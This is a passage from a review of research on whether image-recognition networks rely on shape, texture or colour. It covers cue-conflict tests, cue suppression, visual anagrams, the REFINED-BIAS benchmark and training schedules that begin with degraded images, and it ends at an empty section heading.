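*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined why CLIP models cope unusually well with unfamiliar images, and separated the effect of more images of the same kind from the effect of more kinds of image. CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while most models lose about 12.

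A more accurate network usually does better on unfamiliar images too, so the team measured only the part that ordinary accuracy does not explain:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

The function β gives the accuracy expected on the new images from a standard network with the same ImageNet accuracy. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves ρ unchanged, so the amount of data alone could not explain CLIP's robustness.

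To test the effect of language on robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network on the photographs and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The network trained with text was no more robust than standard ImageNet networks of the same accuracy. Both networks learned from a fairly small collection, and the best one trained with text classified only 31.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

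The team then did the reverse with 15 million captioned photographs from a more varied collection. They searched the captions for category names, discarded the rest of the text and trained a network without any language model. It performed as well as a network trained with CLIP's method. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust almost entirely because its training images are diverse. Language helps indirectly, since captions let researchers train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

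The result makes the drawings, logos and toys in web collections a more likely cause of CLIP models' higher scores on cue-conflict images than the captions. But robustness is not the same as a preference for shape, so confirming this would require cue-conflict scores for pairs of networks like these, trained on the same images with and without text.

### How long a prior keeps its value

A prior can still help a great deal when data is scarce. Zhouluo (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, trained several networks on between 5,000 and 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, without augmentation. Every network improved with more data, but a fully connected network reached only 54.7% accuracy with all 50,000 photographs, while ResNet-18 reached 64.0% with 5,000. Changing the architecture helped more than a tenfold increase in data, although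 ResNet-18 also has more weights and other advantages besides convolution.

Zhouluo also added a prior to the input by giving the networks extra channels that showed edges, brightness gradients or wavelets (patterns of fine and coarse detail). A program computes these channels from the pixels, so they add no new information but make some of the existing information easier to use. Wavelets raised the fully connected network's accuracy from 55.2% to 61.2%, but lowered ResNet-18's from 86.8% to 85.0%. A CNN such as ResNet-18 can already learn edge filters. Removing colour made every network worse. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

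Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, found that a prior remained useful even with practically unlimited data in a task from physics. The network had to predict the next positions of solid objects as they fell and collided. The laws of motion stay the same when the whole scene is shifted, rotated or mirrored, so the team compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to all three changes.

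With few distinct training examples, the equivariant transformer was much more accurate than the ordinary one. Augmentation, which randomly moved and turned the training scenes, closed this gap completely without a built-in prior, provided that the ordinary transformer went through the scenes thousands of times.

It did not replace the prior when computation was the limit. With enough data to make repetition unnecessary, the equivariant transformer's error was about half that of the ordinary one at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Brehmer and colleagues fitted a curve to the best error that each design could reach with C operations:

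$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

By these formulas, the ordinary transformer's error is 2.3 times the equivariant transformer's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. The advantage may be shrinking slowly, but the exponents are uncertain and it could be constant. The operation counts are also idealised, so two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently.

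The equivariant network probably keeps its advantage because its training only searches functions that respect the symmetry. This works because the symmetry of the falling objects is exact. Hue in photographs has no such exact symmetry, since shifting a lemon's hue by 120° turns it cyan, and real lemons are not cyan. An ordinary network can learn from training images that colour matters for lemons and not for cars, but a network with built-in hue invariance could not use that information however many photographs it was trained on.

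## 2022–2026: disputes over how reliance on a cue is measured

Most evidence about which networks favour shape comes from one test, the 1,280 cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. From 2022, several teams changed the images or how they counted answers, and sometimes got the opposite result from the same networks. Comparisons between architectures or training sets may therefore partly reflect the choice of test. Even Kayyam, who argues that architecture causes the preference for texture, attributes much of the disagreement among researchers to their methods.

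### Removing the texture behind the object

In the picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, the skin also covers the background, whereas in the images used in experiments with children, the texture ends at the edge of the object. To test whether this matters, Alexa Tartaglini, Wai Keen Vong and Brenden Lake faded the background of the cue-conflict images towards white in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022).

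They also used the matching task that Ritter and colleagues had adapted from child psychology. In this task, a network matches an anchor image to either an image with the same shape or one with the same texture.

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match in only 2% of trials with the original background, but in slightly more than half with a white background. A ViT, a CLIP-trained ViT and a CNN trained on video from a child's head camera all reached 70–80%. A ResNet-50 trained without labels by a method called DINO reached nearly 100%. The usual classification task gave a similar pattern for the supervised networks, so the background mattered more than the change of task.

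Fading the background only removed evidence for the elephant. It did not change the networks, so it cannot have made them better at processing shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out a similar ambiguity in comparisons between networks. A score for shape relative to texture rises when a network gets better at shape, but also when it gets worse at texture.

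Another reason for caution is that an untrained ResNet-50, with random weights, also strongly preferred the shape match in Tartaglini and colleagues' test. The shape match had exactly the same silhouette as the anchor, in the same place, so even a comparison of raw pixels might have favoured it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with silhouettes of different sizes in random positions. The results varied more, but every model still chose the shape match more than half of the time.

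This rules out overlapping pixels as the whole explanation. But two copies of a silhouette also have the same amount of white space around them wherever they are placed, and a network could match them by that. In a final experiment with unfamiliar shapes and textures, the preference for shape was weaker, but trained networks chose shape more often than untrained ones, so training seems to contribute to that preference.

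### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

A ratio can also hide large differences in ability. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five leading networks on objects with a substituted texture. When the images showed only an object's outer contour and no shading, the networks named the shape's category in 35% of trials and the texture's in 27%. People who were told which cue to name got the shape right in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. As ratios, these are shape scores of 56% for the networks and 61% for people, although people recognised the shape two and a half times as often. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differed.

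Doshi and colleagues therefore designed a test that a network can pass only by using the arrangement of an object's parts. Each item is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model that only adds up evidence from separate pieces would give both pictures the same answer.

A diffusion model creates these pairs. At each step, it predicts which noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. The program then rearranges the pieces, gets a second prediction for an elephant, moves that prediction back into the original arrangement and combines the two predictions. After many steps, the same pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

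A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. If f is the network, x the two pictures in pair i and y their categories, the *configural shape score* is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

With nine categories, guessing would give 1/81, or about 1.2%. Becoming worse at texture cannot raise this score.

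The 86 models that Doshi and colleagues tested ranged from almost no success to nearly human performance. A supervised ViT scored 23.6%, while a ViT of the same size trained on images and captions with SigLIP scored 77.8%. Both classified about 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Their designs are essentially the same, so the difference must come mainly from training. The test pictures resemble paintings in black on grey, and web collections contain many paintings while ImageNet contains few, so part of the difference could come from familiarity with the style.

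Three methods that raise the usual shape score had little or no effect on this one:

- training on stylised images
- adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to fool the network
- keeping only the strongest responses in each layer, the technique that Li and colleagues used

These methods evidently change which cue a network follows without making it much better at relating distant parts. That fits Baker and colleagues' suspicion that training on stylised images teaches a CNN mostly local shape. Across all 86 models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64, so each score accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

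A network might still have solved the anagrams by using the seams, where different pieces meet in each arrangement. BagNets provide a check because they use only small patches, which can straddle a seam but cannot cover the whole animal, and they performed near chance.

Doshi and colleagues also examined how a successful ViT, trained with the self-supervised method DINOv2, reached its score of 61.1%. They restricted each patch to exchanging information with patches one or two steps away, one block at a time, and the score fell sharply when they did this in the middle blocks. When they instead blocked these neighbours and kept only the distant patches, the score hardly changed. Restricting attention to near neighbours had less effect in the supervised ViT with the low score. Both networks could connect distant patches from the first block, but only the DINOv2 one depended heavily on those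 connections. Training therefore determines how much a network uses the global shape information that its architecture makes accessible.

### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues raise more general objections to cue conflict. When two cues disagree, a network may follow the more conspicuous one even if it does not need that cue to recognise an ordinary photograph. Forcing a choice between shape and texture also leaves out colour. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the surface, so the texture cue in each image is mixed with other cues. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

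Burgert and colleagues instead used cue suppression, which weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy remains. For datasets with different numbers of categories, they correct for guessing:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here A is accuracy, and R is 1 if suppression has no effect and 0 if it reduces the network to guessing. For the comparison with people, they instead divided accuracy after suppression by the original accuracy.

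To disrupt global shape, the study cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces; for local shape, it used a 6 by 6 grid. To weaken texture, it applied a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so fine patterns fade while strong edges remain. It removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

The test used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. Most were images that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so the sample was unusually easy. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of category names rather than icons.

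| Share of accuracy retained (%) | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
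| EfficientNetV2 | 92.6 | 42.3 | 89.7 | 95.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 43.7 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

All the models, and people, lost the most when the 36 small pieces were out of order. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training more than doubled what the same ResNet-50 architecture retained, from 27.6% to 61.8%. The ViT did about as well as the ResNet with modern training, and the CLIP ViT came closest to people.

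The meaning of "local shape" in this test depends on the size of the shuffled pieces. The 36 smaller pieces are each about 37 pixels wide, and the nine larger ones about 75. The basic ResNet-50 performed well on the larger pieces and badly on the smaller ones, so it must have needed patterns wider than 37 pixels. These could be parts of an object, such as a dog's face, or coarse textures, such as large bricks. Shuffling breaks up both.

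Shuffling also creates artificial edges. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams of a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 retained 54.0% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 6.9% with full shuffling. The seams may therefore account for up to half of the loss for this model and grid.

Some of the advantage of modern training may come from practice with such edges. Burgert and colleagues warn that some augmentations resemble the suppression methods. CutMix, for instance, pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another. According to the training settings they list, the three CNNs that retained more than 60% in the local-shape test had all trained with CutMix, while EfficientNet, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV3 had not. ConvMixer, however, retained only 43.7% despite training with CutMix. EfficientNet's figure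 was low even though its training included 300 million additional photographs, so more images alone did not make it less dependent on local shape.

The scoring rule also widened the gap between networks and people. An answer counted only if the network assigned more than half of the total probability to the right category. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the most probable category instead, ConvNeXtV2 retained 74.8% with local shape disrupted, close to the human 76.3%, and the order of the cues stayed the same.

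### What happens without colour

Colour mattered least for people and for every model in the table except ConvMixer. ConvMixer lost more accuracy without colour than with global shape disrupted, but still less than with texture weakened. On greyscale photographs, the networks retained between 85.9% (MobileNetV3) and 98.7% (EfficientNet) of their accuracy. Greyscale conversion removes hue completely, whereas the filter that weakens texture leaves much of it, so uneven suppression of the cues cannot explain why colour came last.

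The 16 categories are broad, and recognising a bird requires less colour information than telling bird species apart. Burgert and colleagues therefore also analysed all 1,000 ImageNet categories separately. Local shape mattered more than colour in 94.2% of the categories, and texture mattered more than colour in 77.6%. The categories that depended unusually strongly on colour included sunglasses, swimsuits, ladles and coffee pots. None of these has a typical colour the way a lemon does, so their results may have another cause, such as confusion with a very similar category.

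With two cues suppressed at once, networks did best when only shape was left, did worse with only texture, and lost almost all accuracy with only colour. Networks trained from scratch on smaller collections of photographs depended more on colour and texture than networks pretrained on ImageNet. Training on a large and varied collection therefore seems to weaken the early advantage of colour seen in experiments with small drawings.

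Colour mattered much more outside ordinary photography. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections of medical images and five of satellite images, with the same augmentations as for photographs. Removing colour lowered accuracy substantially in most of the medical collections, which include tissue slides, blood cells and skin. Chest X-rays were unaffected because they are already grey. Weakening texture lowered accuracy moderately for tissue slides and blood cells but only a little for images of skin or the retina.

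Networks trained on satellite images relied most on texture, and their performance also dropped notably without colour. The reliance on texture makes sense because the categories include fields and residential areas, which have characteristic patterns but no fixed outline. The team suggests that colour helps because it often goes with a type of land cover. Shuffling pieces of the satellite images reduced performance less than shuffling pieces of photographs did. Satellite networks that were first trained on ImageNet were less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour and slightly more sensitive to the loss of shape.

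Every model was a ResNet-50, so these differences come from the images and labels. However, the same filter may remove much more useful information from an aerial photograph of a field than from a photograph of a dog. This problem also affects the comparison between shape and texture within photographs.

### Comparing losses at equal damage

Burgert and colleagues' measurements to check their methods suggest that the comparison was uneven. The bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail, by two measures, while shuffling with the 6 by 6 grid left only 15–21% of the edge structure. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling could therefore mean that networks rely more on shape, or that shuffling does more damage.

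*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, by Ning Jiang, Tianyi Luo and colleagues (July 2026), proposes a common scale for the damage an alteration does. Measures of edge structure are not enough because they depend on exact alignment. Moving a photograph five pixels to the side changes these measures greatly but leaves the object just as easy to recognise. Jiang and colleagues instead measured how much an alteration mixes up the categories.

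Their program divides an image into 21 overlapping regions at three scales and summarises the coarse and fine patterns in each region with wavelets. It then uses the 800 unaltered photographs to find the directions in this data that best separate the 16 categories. Altered photographs go through the same calculation, with the directions fixed. If z is the resulting vector for an image, μ with subscript k the average for category k, n the number of images in that category and μ the average for all images, the separation between categories is

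$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k\lVert \mu_k-\mu\rVert^2}{\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}\lVert z_i-\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

The top measures how far apart the categories are, and the bottom how spread out the images are within each category. The *Semantic Degradation Index* (SDI) is the proportion of this separation that an alteration removes:

$$\text{SDI} = 1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If J is 4 for the clean photographs and 1 after blurring, for example, the SDI is 0.75.

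Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and grid distortion, which stretches and squeezes different parts of an image, to disrupt shape. They applied both at many strengths and compared how much accuracy networks retained at similar SDI values. All five CNNs retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion. This suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

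Jiang and colleagues also replaced both suppression methods, so the calibration may not explain the reversal. Grid distortion keeps neighbouring parts connected without seams, so a network that uses short stretches of contour may still detect them when they are bent. Gaussian blur softens edges more than the bilateral filter does. Burgert and colleagues found that it left 66% of the shape information, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter, and also left less of the texture.

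The results at a single strength of each method point the same way.

| Share of accuracy retained (%) | Blur | Distortion | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 72.3 | 87.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4 | 74.5 | 89.8 |
| EfficientNet | 75.5 | 72.7 | 94.1 |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 90.4 |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0 | 72.1 | 95.4 |
| Swin | 79.5 | 84.2 | 96.9 |
| BEiTv2 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 98.8 |
| DeiT3 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 99.1 |
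| ViT, trained on ImageNet | 73.1 | 78.4 | 90.3 |
| ViT, trained with CLIP | 85.2 | 85.9 | 95.1 |

Four of the five CNNs, all except EfficientNet, lost more under blur even before the damage was matched. The choice of methods and strengths was therefore enough to reverse most of the result. Finding out what calibration adds would require applying the index to the original shuffling and bilateral filter.

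The index itself has a weakness, because it uses the same 800 photographs to find the separating directions and to calculate the baseline, J for clean images. The program keeps up to 512 numbers for each photograph, and with so few photographs it could separate the categories fairly well even if they had been assigned at random. Part of the baseline is therefore due to chance, and altering the images can reduce that part without removing anything useful for recognition. Blur and distortion may not reduce it equally. Finding the directions with one set of photographs and calculating the index with another would avoid the problem. Jiang and colleagues report similar trends with three other measures of separation, but those measures do not help if they rely on the same fitted directions.

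Neither study therefore settles whether CNNs rely more on shape or on texture. Their results on colour agree, since converting images to greyscale reduced the performance of all ten of Jiang's models less than blur or distortion did.

The ViTs generally retained more than the CNNs, but training could explain much of this. Under blur, the ViTs ranged from 73.1% to 93.5%, with the lowest closer to the CNN average of 68.3% than to the best ViT. Jiang and colleagues also used the networks' internal features to predict brain activity recorded while eight people viewed the unaltered photographs. Blurring or distorting the networks' input worsened these predictions less for the ViTs than for the CNNs. The ViTs' advantage therefore appears in their internal features as well as their final classifications, but this does not show whether it comes from architecture or training.

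### Cleaner pictures and separate scores

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, by Pum Jun Kim, Seung-Ah Lee and colleagues (2026), still compares shape with texture but uses new images and a new score. Its test, REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten of these have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each image presents only one cue.

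The team asked 88 people to identify the cues in the old and new images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on texture was 0.29 for the old images and 0.80 for the new ones, while agreement on shape was 0.73 for the old images and 0.98 for the new ones. Many of the old textures were therefore hard to identify. This casts doubt on the human score of 96%, since people may have chosen the shape partly because they could not name the texture. The new images are clearer partly because the team left out objects such as bottles and chairs, which have no characteristic surface.

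Kim and colleagues also changed how they counted answers. The original test allows only 16 categories, although ImageNet networks are trained on 1,000. When the team allowed all 1,000, CNNs recognised the shape in 4% of the original test's images and the texture in 21%, on average. With only 16 categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Dividing the shape average by the sum of the two averages gives a shape score of 16% with 1,000 categories and 40% with 16, for the same networks and images.

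Their own measure, *sensitivity*, depends on how high the correct category ranks among all 1,000:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here r is the rank of the correct category for image i. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and hundredth as 1/100. The team calculates sensitivity separately for shape and texture, so a network can do well on both. It then divides shape sensitivity by the sum of the two to get the network's preference for shape.

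The new test changes several earlier comparisons.

| Comparison | Cue-conflict images | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Texture share of 77% | Texture share of 49% |
| Adversarial training | Larger shift towards shape than with methods that target shape | No significant shift |
| Swin compared with ViT | Weaker preference for shape | Higher sensitivity to shape |
| Three CLIP-type ViTs | Clear preference for shape in one | Clear preference for shape in all three |
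| Network weights stored less precisely | Preference for shape rises | Preference and both sensitivities fall |

The last row shows most clearly how a ratio can mislead. Rounding a network's weights more and more coarsely lowers its accuracy. On the old images, this made the network appear more biased towards shape, but the separate scores show that it had become worse at recognising both cues.

Swin, whose attention is local, was more sensitive to shape than the ViT, which is some evidence against the idea that local connections encourage reliance on texture. But the images contain local as well as global shape, so Swin could still be worse at relating distant parts of an image.

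Kim and colleagues support their test partly by showing that it gives the results they expected. For example, they expected training on altered textures to increase the preference for shape, and on the new images it did. This is limited evidence, because their expectations could be wrong. The effect on the old images was not significant, but this does not mean much because some groups contained only three networks.

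REFINED-BIAS shows one cue per image, so it measures how well a network recognises each cue but not which one it follows when both are present. Its shape and texture cues also come from different categories, so the balance between the two scores depends on which objects the team selected.

### Silhouettes without surfaces and surfaces without outlines

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested single cues on a larger scale in a study in the journal *iScience*. They compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), an article from the Swiss news outlet Südostschweiz. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were plain black silhouettes. Others showed only a surface, such as fur, with no visible outline. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled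 the picture, keeping its details without its usual outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks did consistently worse than people when only the silhouette was available. The article's explanation is that networks depend mainly on local details and textures.

The silhouette results show that networks are worse than people at using an outline on its own, but not that they ignore outlines in ordinary photographs. Solid black shapes are also unusual in most training sets, and Baker and colleagues found in 2018 that changing a silhouette from black to white made it much harder for a CNN to recognise. The pictures made up of many small objects do not test texture alone, because each copy still has an outline. Still, the study covers far more networks than most, and its results suggest that no design or training method in common use yet gives a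 network human-like recognition of all these images.

### Whether a preference for shape predicts better performance

Geirhos and colleagues claimed that preferring shape makes networks more accurate and robust, which was one reason for wanting networks to do so. But in Gavrikov and Keuper's 2024 study of 48 ResNet-50s, networks with a stronger preference for shape were less accurate on ImageNet. Burgert and colleagues cite the study as evidence that neither a shape nor a texture preference reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

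Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with 32 ResNet-50s on the old images. But when they compared different architectures with similar training, models with a stronger preference for shape tended to be more accurate. On the REFINED-BIAS images, this was true in both comparisons.

The way the old score works may explain part of the conflict. Twelve of the 32 ResNet-50s had undergone adversarial training, which raises the old shape score and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so this group alone could produce much of the negative correlation. The correlation does not show that recognising shape well is harmful, because adversarial training did not improve the networks' recognition of shape or texture on the new test.

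Sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture both rose with accuracy, as expected if each cue adds useful evidence. However, all these results are correlations, and better training could improve all three without any one causing another.

Global shape may matter more for unusual images than for ordinary ones. Two ViTs had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but one recognised more than three times as many pairs in the anagram test as the other, so high ImageNet accuracy does not require much ability to relate distant parts. Doshi and colleagues found that networks with higher anagram scores were also more robust to noise and relied more on the object than on its background. But the networks with the highest scores had also learned from large and varied image collections, which could improve robustness on their own.

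The tests measure different abilities, so a network can rank high on one and low on another without any contradiction.

| Test | What it measures | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict (Geirhos and colleagues) | Preference | Which cue decides the answer when two disagree? | Texture fills the background, and a ratio hides how well the network recognises either cue |
| Textured silhouettes (Tartaglini and colleagues) | Preference | Is an image more similar to one with the same shape or one with the same texture? | Untrained networks can also favour shape |
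| Cue suppression (Burgert and colleagues) | Reliance | How much accuracy remains when one cue is weaker? | The alterations do unequal damage |
| Suppression at matched damage (Jiang and colleagues) | Reliance | Which loss is larger when the damage is similar? | The damage scale is fitted to its own baseline images |
| REFINED-BIAS (Kim and colleagues) | Sensitivity | How well does a network recognise each cue alone? | Shape and texture come from different categories |
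| Silhouettes and surfaces (Kato, He and colleagues) | Sensitivity | Can a network recognise an object from its outline or surface alone? | The images are unlike most training photographs |
| Visual anagrams (Doshi and colleagues) | Global shape | Can a network tell apart two arrangements of the same pieces? | There are only nine categories, in one painted style |

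## 2024–2026: training that begins with little colour and detail

Most training procedures give a network images of the same quality throughout. Human newborns, by contrast, see a blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured world because their cones, the retinal cells responsible for colour and fine detail, are immature.

Some researchers think babies benefit from starting with poor vision. A baby who can't yet see much colour or fine texture has to recognise objects by their form and brightness, and may keep doing so after its sight improves. If the same is true of networks, two networks that train on the same sharp and degraded images in different orders should end up relying on different cues.

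### Children who gained sight late

Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang, Priti Gupta and colleagues tested the idea for colour in a 2024 *Science* study. According to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, the study involved children from Project Prakash, which treats reversible blindness in India. The children were born with dense cataracts that were removed years later. Their retinas had matured by then, so they had good colour vision as soon as they could see.

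The children identified objects in colour and greyscale pictures. Removing colour made no difference to children with normal sight, but the late-sighted children did significantly worse. The team suggested that these children had learned to depend too much on colour because they had never had to manage without it.

That conclusion depends on how one compares the two groups. Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, point out that some of the normally sighted children were right almost every time, so colour could hardly improve their scores. They reanalysed the data in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 0.20 and a rise from 90% to 95% as 0.75. The difference between the groups disappeared in this analysis, and depending on the prior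 assumptions, the data were 3 to 33 times more probable under a model in which colour helped both groups equally.

Two referees reproduced this result, but one of them, Henrik Singmann, argued that log-odds are not necessarily a better scale here than percentages. Wallis and Martin also pointed out in an earlier version of their paper that every child saw the greyscale pictures before the colour ones, so some of the improvement with colour could have come from practice. The evidence from children is therefore uncertain.

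The *Science* study also tested the hypothesis on AlexNet, where the researchers could control the order of the training images. One network trained on greyscale images and then on colour images, and another trained only on colour images. In such experiments, the first half of training typically contains no colour (Munshi, Jang and colleagues, 2024, *Biomimetic-inspired resilient learning*). The grey-first network recognised both kinds of image well and coped with other colour changes, while the colour-only network did poorly on greyscale and hue-shifted images.

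The colour-only network had not been trained on greyscale images, which could explain its poor results even if training order had no effect. A third network was therefore trained on colour images first and greyscale second. It did worse on greyscale images than the grey-first network, even though it had seen them more recently. The grey-first network had learned to use brightness and changed little when training switched to colour. The colour-first network did change when training switched to greyscale, but not enough to do as well on those images.

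This is good evidence that training order can affect how much a CNN depends on colour. It doesn't show a preference for shape over texture, because greyscale images keep their texture.

### Three curves from birth to age 25

Earlier work had concentrated on blur, and *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* describes the increase in shape preference from blurry-to-clear training as modest. Lu and colleagues added contrast and replaced a few fixed stages with continuous change. They fitted smooth curves for acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity to measurements of human vision from birth to 25 years. At each point in training, the network has an "age" in months, and a program degrades the images to match vision at that age. They call this schedule the developmental visual diet.

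For acuity, the program blurs the image. Someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal vision can see from 600 feet. If w is the width of the image in pixels and x is the acuity written as a fraction, the width of the blur is

$$\sigma = \frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\,x}$$

For an image 224 pixels wide, this gives about 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.

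For colour, the program mixes the photograph with its greyscale version. The share of the colour version, S, rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult:

$$I_t = (1-S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$$

Contrast needs a further step. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, each with its own power. The program deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

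$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here t is the age in months, P_max is the power of the strongest wave in the image, and C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how quickly it falls. With β at 0.0001 and C at 0, the program deletes all waves with less than one ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. The outline of a lemon against a dark table depends largely on strong waves, while the faint pits in its peel depend on weak ones.

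### How far the preference moved

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, and on a smaller version with 280,000. They tried 48 combinations of settings on the smaller set and selected three, which differ mainly in how fast the network "ages". Slower ageing means more training on degraded images. All tests used sharp images.

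| Schedule | Months of age per pass through the data | Shape score, small ecoset (%) | Shape score, full ecoset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sharp images throughout) | – | 32 | 34 |
| Fast | 4 | 73 | 70 |
| Medium | 2 | 82 | 83 |
| Slow | 1 | 94 | 90 |

The slow schedule brought the network into the human range, with shape scores above the 87% of Google's 22-billion-weight ViT. The comparison is rough, because Lu and colleagues report the median of the scores for the 16 cue-conflict categories, whereas the usual score pools all the images. They also chose the three schedules partly by their shape scores, which could inflate the results on the small set. But the same settings worked on full ecoset and on ImageNet without further tuning.

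The fast schedule, which produced a moderate shift towards shape, raised accuracy on ordinary ecoset photographs from 63.0% to 65.0%. The medium schedule produced a larger shift and lowered accuracy on the same photographs by 4.3 points.

The medium schedule also raised the shape score substantially in all eight other architectures tested, including AlexNet, VGG-16, an ordinary ViT and DeiT. It worked in networks trained without labels too. Each architecture was trained only once, but the score rose every time, which is strong evidence that neither convolution nor attention fixes a network's preference between shape and texture.

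### Hidden shapes and damaged images

A network can get a high cue-conflict score by using local shape, so Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench. Its 6,874 images show scenes whose elements form a larger object, such as a village whose buildings form the shape of a cat. The local surfaces belong to the scene, so a network has to use the overall arrangement to find the hidden object.

An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the images, one trained on stylised photographs in 14.3%, and one trained with the slow schedule in 36.2%. This suggests that the network learns more about global shape from the schedule than from stylised photographs. Training on blurred images may have helped, because the broad pattern that forms the hidden shape survives blurring better than the details of the scene.

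The network also beat three general-purpose models of the time, GPT-4o (15.2%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%) and Llama 4 Scout (12.5%), but this comparison is less informative than it looks. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted these models to spot the shape. In the prompt given in their Methods section, however, they ask only for one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so an answer like "village" would be reasonable.

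Robustness also improved. On severely damaged images, the medium schedule gave about twice the baseline's accuracy under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times under defects such as missing pixels. The gain on blurred images is unsurprising because the schedule trains on them, but it adds no noise to images, so the gain under noise reflects a more general effect.

The network also withstood adversarial attacks better. Under one standard attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the baseline. However, the strongest version of this attack changed pixel values by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training often prepares networks for changes about 16 times as large, and Lu and colleagues used changes of that size to train networks for comparison. Those networks resisted the related attacks well but did worse than the schedule-trained network under random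 noise. Their training also took 4.6 times as long.

### Contrast does most of the work

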